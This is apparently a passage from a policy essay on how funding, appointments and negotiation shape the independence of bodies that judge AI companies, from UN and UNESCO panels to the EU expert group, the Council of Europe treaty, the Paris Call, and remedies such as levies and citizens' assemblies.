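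The most likely distortion is industrial selection, as with the drug companies, except that these funders may sincerely hold the views they fund. Elmore may be right about the motive, or Coefficient Giving may think that protest movements achieve little. Either way, groups that try to make AI safer as companies build it can hire, but groups that want companies to stop building it have trouble doing so. Coefficient Giving seems aware of the danger. In October 2025 it said that too much of the field's money came from it and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots".

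Some recipients limit funders' influence by restricting the money they accept. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. GiveWell (2017), which recommends charities and shares its origins with Coefficient Giving, lets Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures pay no more than 20% of its operating costs. But MIRI, whose leaders want a worldwide halt, had no published policy on gifts from lab employees when Transformer asked.

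MIRI may never need one, since Transformer expects it and PauseAI US to get little of the Anthropic money. That prediction can be tested from spring 2027, when employees can give freely. Many are likely to give through donor-advised funds, which don't have to reveal which donor was behind each grant, so the prediction will have to be checked against the recipients' own accounts.

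## International organisations

Anthropic's employees may soon decide which charities can grow, but they have no vote at the United Nations (UN). Governments create international organisations, appoint or elect the people who run them, pay the compulsory dues and can leave. A company that dislikes a verdict therefore usually has to persuade a government to act for it. But this also exposes the organisations to pressure from governments, which buy AI for their armies, police and benefit offices and want their own AI companies to succeed.

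Members' dues seldom cover an international organisation's whole budget, and gifts make up the rest. In 2022 and 2023, compulsory dues supplied less than a fifth of the World Health Organization's budget. Most of the rest was earmarked by donors, and the Gates Foundation, whose fortune came from Microsoft, was among the largest. As at the Vatican, it matters who funds the office that wrote the judgement, as well as who funds the whole organisation.

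### What a member state can do

In 2016 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, helped produce a report on climate change and World Heritage sites. The Australian government saw a draft that discussed the Great Barrier Reef and objected, partly because the report might put off tourists. As a result, the published version did not mention Australia.

UNESCO's members have also defied its largest funder. In October 2011 they admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, although American law would then bar the United States from paying its dues, which made up 22% of the budget. The United States stopped paying, and UNESCO had to cut its programmes. The vote was a clear judgement against the organisation's interest, though the governments that voted for it did not have to make up the loss.

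### How a sentence loses its force

Most moral texts from international organisations need broad consent, so delegates negotiate them line by line. Suppose a drafting committee starts with "Governments must never use AI to score their citizens' behaviour." Nobody wants to defend such scoring, but four delegations ask for changes.

| Change | Reason the delegate gives | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Must never" becomes "should not" | Parliament at home has not voted for a ban | The rule becomes advice |
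| Only "unjustified" scoring counts | Tax offices score returns to find fraud | Each government decides what is justified |
| The text is "without prejudice to national security" | No delegate may bind the intelligence services | The agencies most likely to do it are exempt |
| Governments will "assess the need for measures" | Legal systems differ | A government can comply by holding a meeting |

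The committee settles on "Governments should assess the need for measures on unjustified scoring of citizens' behaviour, without prejudice to national security." Some of the reasons for the changes are good, especially the tax example, and no delegate opposed the original sentence. Readers of the final text alone can't tell which government asked for which change, but comparing it with an early draft will at least show what the negotiators gave up.

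A text that every government must accept tends to be vaguer than one that a few like-minded countries write, because more governments can object to each clause. If each of 193 members had a 1% chance of objecting to a clause, and their objections were unrelated, the clause would get through untouched about 14% of the time. With six governments, it would get through 94% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real governments object in blocs. The clauses that survive have unusually wide support.

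### The European Commission's expert group

The best-documented case of such drafting involved experts rather than diplomats. In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces European Union (EU) law, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines. The group had 52 members, and its chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. A separate and much smaller EU body of ethics advisers had already published a statement on AI. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes that statement as the cornerstone of the coming guidelines. The advisers had warned against letting industry, or any other single group, dominate the debate.

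Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the new group. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he writes that it began with four ethicists and 48 others, most notably people from industry. He and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

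According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä first gently asked him whether "non-negotiable" could be removed, and then industry representatives and other members who wanted a "positive vision" insisted on removing "red lines" too. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger complained that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" and that their concrete recommendations had no real normative substance. The final text, published on 8 April, listed citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns". The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped Metzinger with wording that was left out, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

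Metzinger may be biased, since he lost the argument. But he also called the resulting guidelines the best in the world on their subject, in an op-ed reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, so it is unlikely that he simply wanted to wreck them.

The Commission presented the guidelines as a first step, to be followed by a trial with companies, and the text stated that it was no substitute for regulation. On that view, elected legislators should decide what to forbid, while an expert group explains how to build what is allowed. Luciano Floridi, another philosopher in the group, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the guidelines set a clear benchmark for responsible development. He had also accepted a seat on Google's short-lived advisory council, which is a reason to read his argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

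Outsiders could not check the other members' interests. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence because they contained personal data. It also reports that Access Now, a digital rights group that had criticised industry's weight among the members, took money from technology companies. Publishing the declarations would have helped readers judge both industry and its critics.

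### UNESCO

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It is firmer than the European guidelines in at least one place, where it rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China and other governments that watch their citizens closely agreed to that sentence, probably because the recommendation isn't binding. States report on their progress, but UNESCO can't punish them for ignoring it.

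In February 2024, after the Recommendation was finished, eight companies, including Microsoft, agreed to apply it. Digital Watch's *Microsoft, Salesforce, Lenovo, among eight tech firms adopting UNESCO’s AI ethics framework* reports that they promised to identify and reduce harm from their products and to use an assessment tool that UNESCO recommends. Microsoft and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica chair UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI. In *Positioning Artificial Intelligence innovation ethics and regulation* (2023), Telefónica argued that self-regulation offers "great opportunities", though it also wanted global guidelines and some regulation.

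UNESCO's business council could not have weakened the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which was already in force, but it could still affect which parts UNESCO emphasises. Microsoft sells AI to governments, so a council that it co-chairs is a poor place to develop advice on what governments should refuse to buy. One test of UNESCO's independence would be whether it ever says publicly that one of its eight companies has broken the Recommendation.

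The United States will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, for the third time. Announcing the decision in July 2025, it objected to a "globalist, ideological agenda" and the admission of Palestine. It was then supplying about 8% of UNESCO's budget, much less than before 2011. Leaving takes away one of Washington's ways to put pressure on UNESCO, but UNESCO will need to replace the money, and companies with AI products to promote might offer it.

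### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General*, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed 40 names, with no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appointed them for three years from February 2026.

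The UN General Assembly voted on the members of its artificial intelligence panel as a single list, so no government could reject an individual nominee. The United States called for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Its delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's powers. Ukraine abstained because it considered the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, a conflict of interest.

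The panel's members are well protected from governments once appointed. They promise not to take instructions from any government, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the UN does not review or approve their findings. The climate scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) must get governments to approve the summary of each report line by line. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and nominations, and that richer countries opposed this. Almost everyone agreed on keeping technology companies out.

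The UN's 40-member panel on AI is not fully independent of companies. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* identifies one as a Microsoft research scientist, and another directs research at Google DeepMind. The United Nations nevertheless called the members "independent of any government, company or institution" in a press release. People who build AI systems know things the other members don't, and four votes in 40 can't carry a decision. But an employee of Google DeepMind depends on the company even when serving in a personal capacity.

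#### What it has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced a preliminary report in July, about three months after its first meeting. It found that AI's abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that institutions able to assess risk independently are still "embryonic". It also warned that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability. The panel published this warning although it was probably unwelcome to the companies that employ four of its members and to the governments of the United States and China.

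Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI must declare their financial, professional and personal interests, but the declarations were not published with the panel's report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, and also object that the list of donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) gives no amounts or conditions. They call for a standing committee on conflicts of interest and rules for when members should withdraw from a discussion, but say that these gaps are not evidence of capture. The article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN body that first proposed the panel and that the website publishing the article has received Omidyar money.

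The report also leaves out disagreements, although the panel's mandate includes recording where scientists disagree. It instead offers a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. Tucker and colleagues argue that the report gives far more space to advanced models and catastrophe than to the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining why, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. The emphasis may be right, but without an account of how the members chose it, a reader can't tell whether it reflects careful ranking or who was on the panel.

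In September the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after Ahmed reported the panel's ties to funders of AI companies. A similar link was already public. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, founded the research organisation LawZero, whose first donors included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Bengio has criticised the AI companies for years, so the link is weak evidence that his judgement is biased. A published declaration of interests would have let readers reach that conclusion before a journalist raised the question.

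The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI and bars it from prescribing policy. It can tell a government that nobody knows how to control a system reliably, but not that the government should stop someone from building it.

### Evidence without verdicts

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, about 30 countries nominated advisers, and the British government supplied the secretariat. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the known safeguards work, but it does not recommend policies.

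Leaving out moral verdicts gives the report some protection. Experts nominated by China and the United States could work on the first edition because neither government had to accept conclusions about what it should do. Companies can dispute the report's measurements but can't dismiss its writers as campaigners. The United States still declined to back the second edition, which contained no more policy advice than the first.

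The writers cannot avoid some moral choices, such as which risks deserve a chapter and how much weight to give uncertain evidence when the possible harm is enormous. Someone who fears unemployment more than bioweapons would have organised the report differently. The report also deliberately does not say what should be done, which leaves that judgement to readers, including governments with an AI industry to promote. It is most useful to a synod or medical association that needs facts about AI and prefers not to get them from a lab.

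### When the judged sit at the table

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, was the first binding international treaty on the subject. Early drafts treated public bodies and companies alike. Several governments, led by the United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to cover only the public sector.

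Under the compromise, governments must apply the convention's rules to their own agencies and to contractors acting for them. For other companies, each government may either apply the rules or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Each country must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, but it could meet this requirement by considering a ban and deciding against it.

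The governments were writing rules for themselves, and they exempted the activities they least want supervised. In return, the United States signed the convention. The exemptions weakened the convention, but it would also have been much weaker without the country that has the most advanced AI companies. The United States has not ratified it, though, so the benefit of the compromise is still uncertain.

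Companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside governments on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the next day's list of nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States took part in the talks but did not sign, and that Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

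The declaration commits all signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards and to independent evaluation by third parties. But its paragraph on developers commits them to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Anthropic's existing arrangement with METR lets the company redact evidence, so Anthropic could keep this promise without changing anything. The declaration sets no deadlines, shared limits on risk or penalties and, like the Rome Call, provides for no inspector.

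It also does not name any use of AI that should be forbidden, although it set out to make AI safe. In September 2025, Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI researchers had asked governments to agree on such red lines by 2026 (Armangau, 2025, *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders in call*). The document came seven weeks before the end of that year.

Some firm commitments survived. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which only they could promise. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The list of urgent priorities in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification", a word missing from the Canadian copy, so somebody either added it late or removed it. The agreement may be worth having, but it is not an outside verdict on the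 companies, because they had to agree to every word.

### Standing, and a route into law

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence includes a sentence on mass surveillance that 193 governments accepted. No church, academy or foundation can claim that for its statements. A campaigner can quote the sentence to a minister whose government agreed to it, which is more awkward for the minister than a quotation from a philosopher. But delegates speak for governments, some of which never asked their citizens, so the text is good evidence of what states are willing to be seen endorsing.

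The other advantage is that the text may become law. UNESCO counted more than 50 countries working to put its Recommendation into practice, and a government that ratifies the Council of Europe's convention is bound by it. In June 2019, two months after publishing the guidelines without red lines, Europe's expert group recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. Two of its ethicists, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, thought the Commission had ignored its experts in a February 2020 policy paper, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. But the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits governments and companies from social scoring that treats people unfairly.

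Legislators restored one of the red lines that the expert group had removed in negotiation. Unlike the experts, they had public debates, recorded votes and the power to overrule an objector. They did not restore the red line on autonomous weapons. At the member states' insistence, the Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

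## Protecting a judge, and relying on several at once

Parliaments can protect moral judges as well as overrule them. A law, charter or contract can make it harder for a company to pay, pick, brief or silence the people who judge it. Most possible safeguards respond to failures that have already happened, and all have drawbacks.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or levy funding, handed out at arm's length | Facebook could stop the yearly instalments to the institute in Munich | Whoever runs the pool gains the influence that donors lose |
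| One fixed term, with no reappointment | DeepMind had the final say over reviewers who served a year at a time | The body keeps losing its most experienced members |
| Limits on later employment | An adviser may hope for a job at the company | Some good candidates will refuse to serve |
| A duty to reply in public | DeepMind answered its reviewers without mentioning Alphabet | A polite refusal satisfies the duty |
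| A guaranteed right to publish | The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI's council opposed erotica | Trade secrets or dangerous details may get out |
| Access fixed by law or contract | Britain's AI Security Institute lost early access to new models for a while | Lawyers may agree to less than goodwill would have given |
| A published record of refused advice | The Axon board's reports seem to have vanished from Axon's website | A company may ask for less advice |

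### Who pays, and for how long

The best evidence that payment arrangements change verdicts comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 factories. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid those auditors a flat fee from a central pool and sent a second team, unannounced, to recheck a fifth of the visits. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

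Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the system mattered more than their character.

In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers put the extra cost at about $400 a year per factory for proper audits and $180 for the rechecks. They also tested a simpler remedy, more than doubling government inspections. Inspectors caught more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

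The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the pool and how much from the rechecks. An ethics pool could copy the random assignment and the flat fee, but not the rechecks, because a moral verdict has no measurement to repeat.

Britain now funds gambling research from a pool. Researchers used to apply to charities such as GambleAware, which relied on voluntary donations from gambling companies. Since April 2025 the companies have had to pay a levy, so a company that dislikes a finding can't withdraw its share. In most cases the levy is between 0.1% and 1.1% of what a company keeps after paying out winnings. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, it raised just under £120m in a year, and public bodies decide how to spend it.

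The levy has not ended the argument about influence. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* reports that academics feared researchers would have to study topics that suit the betting industry. Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest* says others objected to the call for a new research centre because it had invited industry to take part. The centre has since opened, and UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* describes it as free from industry involvement. GambleAware announced that it would close, and Vixio's *GambleAware's Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment* (2025) reports worries that research could become political.

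A levy of 0.1% on an AI company with sales of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year, half of what the ten foundations behind Humanity AI plan to spend together. But the money would rise and fall with the industry's sales, and ministers could change the rate. A multi-year budget set in advance would reduce both problems.

Judges can be rewarded with reappointment as well as money. The European Court of Human Rights has one judge for each member state, who sits on cases against that state. Until 2010 the judges could seek another term, which gave them a reason to please the government that had nominated them. They now serve a single term and have become less inclined to favour their own states. In *Judicial independence and impartiality*, Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023) found that under the new rule, more of the separate opinions judges write alongside rulings criticised the judge's own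 state and fewer defended it. Judges at the EU's Court of Justice can still be reappointed, and *Shaping the Bench* finds that governments consider judges' ideology and influence when deciding whether to reappoint them.

Limiting judges to a single term doesn't remove every reward, because governments may give loyal judges other posts afterwards, as Stiansen points out in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*. American law tries to limit a similar problem in accounting. Since 2002, a firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. An ethics panel could bar members for, say, two years from paid work for any company they had judged. AI labs pay so much more than universities that some younger experts would probably turn down a seat under that rule.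 Paying members during the waiting period would help, though it would add to the panel's budget.

### Replies, publication and access

A coroner in England or Wales who finds that something which contributed to a death could kill others must report it to whoever could act. The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. The Chief Coroner publishes the report and the reply unless there is a compelling reason not to, so a hospital cannot block publication by refusing permission.

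Recipients of coroners' reports often reply late. The law firm TLT notes that there is no legal penalty for failing to reply, and that 25.2% of replies were overdue in July 2025. The Chief Coroner's office now publishes a list every six months of organisations that have not replied. An AI ethics panel with the right to publish could do the same without a new law.

The American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot force anyone to follow its advice. The Transportation Secretary must answer each recommendation within 90 days, with a timetable or the reasons for refusing, according to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations*. The Secretary's department allows itself 30 days for urgent recommendations (DOT, 2026). The board has made over 14,900 recommendations, and recipients have acted favourably on more than 80%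 of them, according to ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations*. The duty to reply is not the only reason, since airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* also found that hundreds of recommendations had waited years while agencies debated the cost.

Congress also gave the NTSB legal power to inspect wreckage and company records and to issue subpoenas. In March 2024, two months after a panel blew off a Boeing jet in flight, the board's chair told senators that the company had still not named the workers on the relevant crew. Boeing then supplied the names. A church or university cannot subpoena an AI lab's records, but it can write into its agreement with the lab what it will see and by when, and publicly report any delay.

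Norway has kept the fullest record of what advice was given and when it was refused. Its oil fund owns shares in more than 8,500 companies. For years a five-member Council on Ethics recommended which companies the fund should drop, and the central bank, Norges Bank, decided. Both published their reasoning, so anyone could see where the bank had disagreed. The bank excluded 88 companies on the Council's advice between 2015 and 2025, according to the Norwegian government's *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*.

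In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the arrangement. Tiger Brokers' *Norway Halts Sovereign Wealth Fund's Ethical Guidelines* reported that this let the fund keep its shares in Microsoft and Amazon, which might have faced exclusion over alleged links to Israel's war in Gaza. Parliament's stated reasons included a grave security situation and the blurring of military and civilian technology, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant's 'Ethical' Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament*. The Council now passes information to the bank but no longer recommends exclusion, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*.

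NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a committee chaired by a former governor of Norges Bank recommended giving the bank more responsibility for following up companies. Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* warns that the new proposals could greatly weaken independent scrutiny. Microsoft could not have dismissed the Council or cut its budget, but the Norwegian parliament could end the Council's main function with one vote.

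### Four judges and one funder

Every judge depends on somebody, so an official who relies on a single judge is exposed to whatever can sway that judge. Consulting several judges helps only if different things can sway them.

Suppose an official consults four bodies about an AI product, and there is a 30% chance that its maker has swayed each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four have been swayed is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%.

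Now suppose all four share a funder with a stake in the company, and there is a 20% chance that the funder sways all of them together. In the other 80% of cases, each body has a separate 12.5% chance of being swayed. Each body's own risk is still 30% (20% plus 12.5% of 80%), but all four are now swayed about 20% of the time, roughly 25 times as often as if their risks were independent.

| | Independent bodies | Bodies with a shared funder |
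|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given body is swayed | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that at least three of the four are swayed | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Chance that all four are swayed | 0.81% | 20.02% |

An auditor who checked the bodies one at a time would find no difference between the four independent ones and the four that share a funder. A single well-protected judge with a 5% chance of being swayed would be less reliable than the four independent bodies together, but much more reliable than the four that share a funder. Adding more bodies with the same funder barely helps. Ten of them would still all fail about 20% of the time, while two independent bodies would both fail only 9% of the time.

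These percentages are invented, and no two real bodies are completely independent, since their members read the same news and often went to the same universities. The calculation also assumes that the official can recognise an honest verdict when one exists. But the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figures, and what several judges have in common still matters more than how many there are.

An official can therefore list each body's funders, main advisers and the people who briefed it, and look for names that appear more than once. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. If the report and the panel reach the same conclusion, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected people, although nobody needs to doubt Bengio's honesty. If a synod, a medical association and a foundation all learned about a model's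 abilities from the same company briefing, they may all repeat the same omission.

### Letting ordinary people set the standard

Some critics doubt that any arrangement of expert judges would be enough. Renee Sieber and Emmanuelle Vaast, researchers at McGill, want a regulator that can refuse AI systems based on the public's standards. In Stuff, they warn of "participation-washing", in which a company or government asks the public for its views but remains free to ignore them. In one experiment, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a version of Claude, but the company decided how to use the result.

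Sieber and Vaast anticipate the objection that AI changes faster than any drug, has no single product to approve and crosses borders. They answer that a regulator could rule on particular decisions, such as releasing a powerful model or using one in policing, hospitals or courts. It could also review cases on a rolling basis and share oversight with other countries. This approach works better for a police force buying face recognition than for a new model that a company uses only internally, because a regulator might not know the model exists.

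Industry would also have reason to capture a regulator with the power to refuse approval. The railroads and truckers Stigler studied fought over this kind of power. Drug companies' fees already pay for much of the American drug regulator's reviewing, so following the medical model would not guarantee freedom from industry money. A public standard would still help, because anyone could check the regulator's decisions against it.

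A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study a question and agree on recommendations, is one way to find out what the public wants. In late 2024 an Irish jury of 24 people considered AI in health care. It called the technology a "defining opportunity" for Ireland but wanted strong laws and insisted that AI should work alongside humans, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The organiser was the Irish Platform for Patient Organisations, Science and Industry (IPPOSI). Its name is a reason to ask who paid and who chose the speakers, but not evidence that they misled the jury. The jurors were asked to advise on how to use AI in health care, which left less room to ask whether to use it.

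A Swiss citizens' assembly on AI published enough detail to be tested properly. The AI centre at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva in November 2025. Officials drew 7,000 addresses at random, 734 people answered a survey, and 40 of those who volunteered took part over four days. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they produced 20 proposals, including an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

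EPFL's AI centre also part-funded the assembly. One of its professors, Marcel Salathé, helped organise it, gave the main introduction to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. The participants later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example, and by the end they viewed AI more favourably than before.

All of this could have innocent causes. People may like a technology more once they understand it, and Switzerland may need more public research. A university that wanted only a favourable verdict would hardly have welcomed a tax on AI providers. The participants chose the issues themselves and rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But that rating doesn't settle the matter, because people who heard one side of an argument would not necessarily know what they had missed. The assembly had no comparison group with different speakers, so nobody can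 tell how much the briefing mattered.

The obvious remedy is to have a body with no stake in the answer write the question, and to let critics and supporters of the technology each choose some of the speakers. Members should also be able to call witnesses, and someone with power has to respond to their proposals. The Swiss organisers promised to publicise the proposals but named no authority that must respond. Ireland may do better. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026.

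Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a worldwide assembly of randomly chosen citizens, independent of labs and governments. They argue that evaluators who are hired by the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds cannot convince a rival country that a lab has slowed down. The assembly's members would owe the labs nothing, but they would need someone to explain the evidence, much of which would come from the labs.

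### When companies pick the verdict they like

Many judges will disagree, and a company can then quote the kindest. This objection covers two practices that need different remedies.

A company that chooses its own judge can look for a lenient one. In Gujarat, auditors and factories told Duflo and colleagues that a factory could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements. Auditors competed on price rather than strictness. The company behind a fictitious surgical gel needed only one careless review board out of three to get approval. Assigning reviewers at random largely solves this problem, but someone other than the company, such as a regulator or a professional body, has to manage the list of reviewers.

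A company may also wait for the verdicts and publicise only a favourable one, which is easier if the unwelcome ones stay secret. Medical journals faced a similar problem with drug trials, and since 2005 the leading ones have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. Ethics reviewers could announce each review of a company when they begin it, so that the public would know if a report never appeared.

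If officials instead always followed the strictest verdict, a single judge, or a rival company with influence over one, could block almost anything. Even if four judges were all honest and each had a 10% chance of wrongly condemning a harmless product, at least one would condemn it 34% of the time.

When judges disagree, an elected official does better to ask why. If the bodies that approve of AI companions for teenagers all take money from the companies that sell them, and those that object do not, the official has reason to trust the approvals less. If the split has nothing to do with money or access, the judges probably weigh loneliness and dependence differently, and the official has to decide how to weigh them anyway. In either case, the official can ask the company to reply in public to its harshest critic before listening to the verdict the company prefers.
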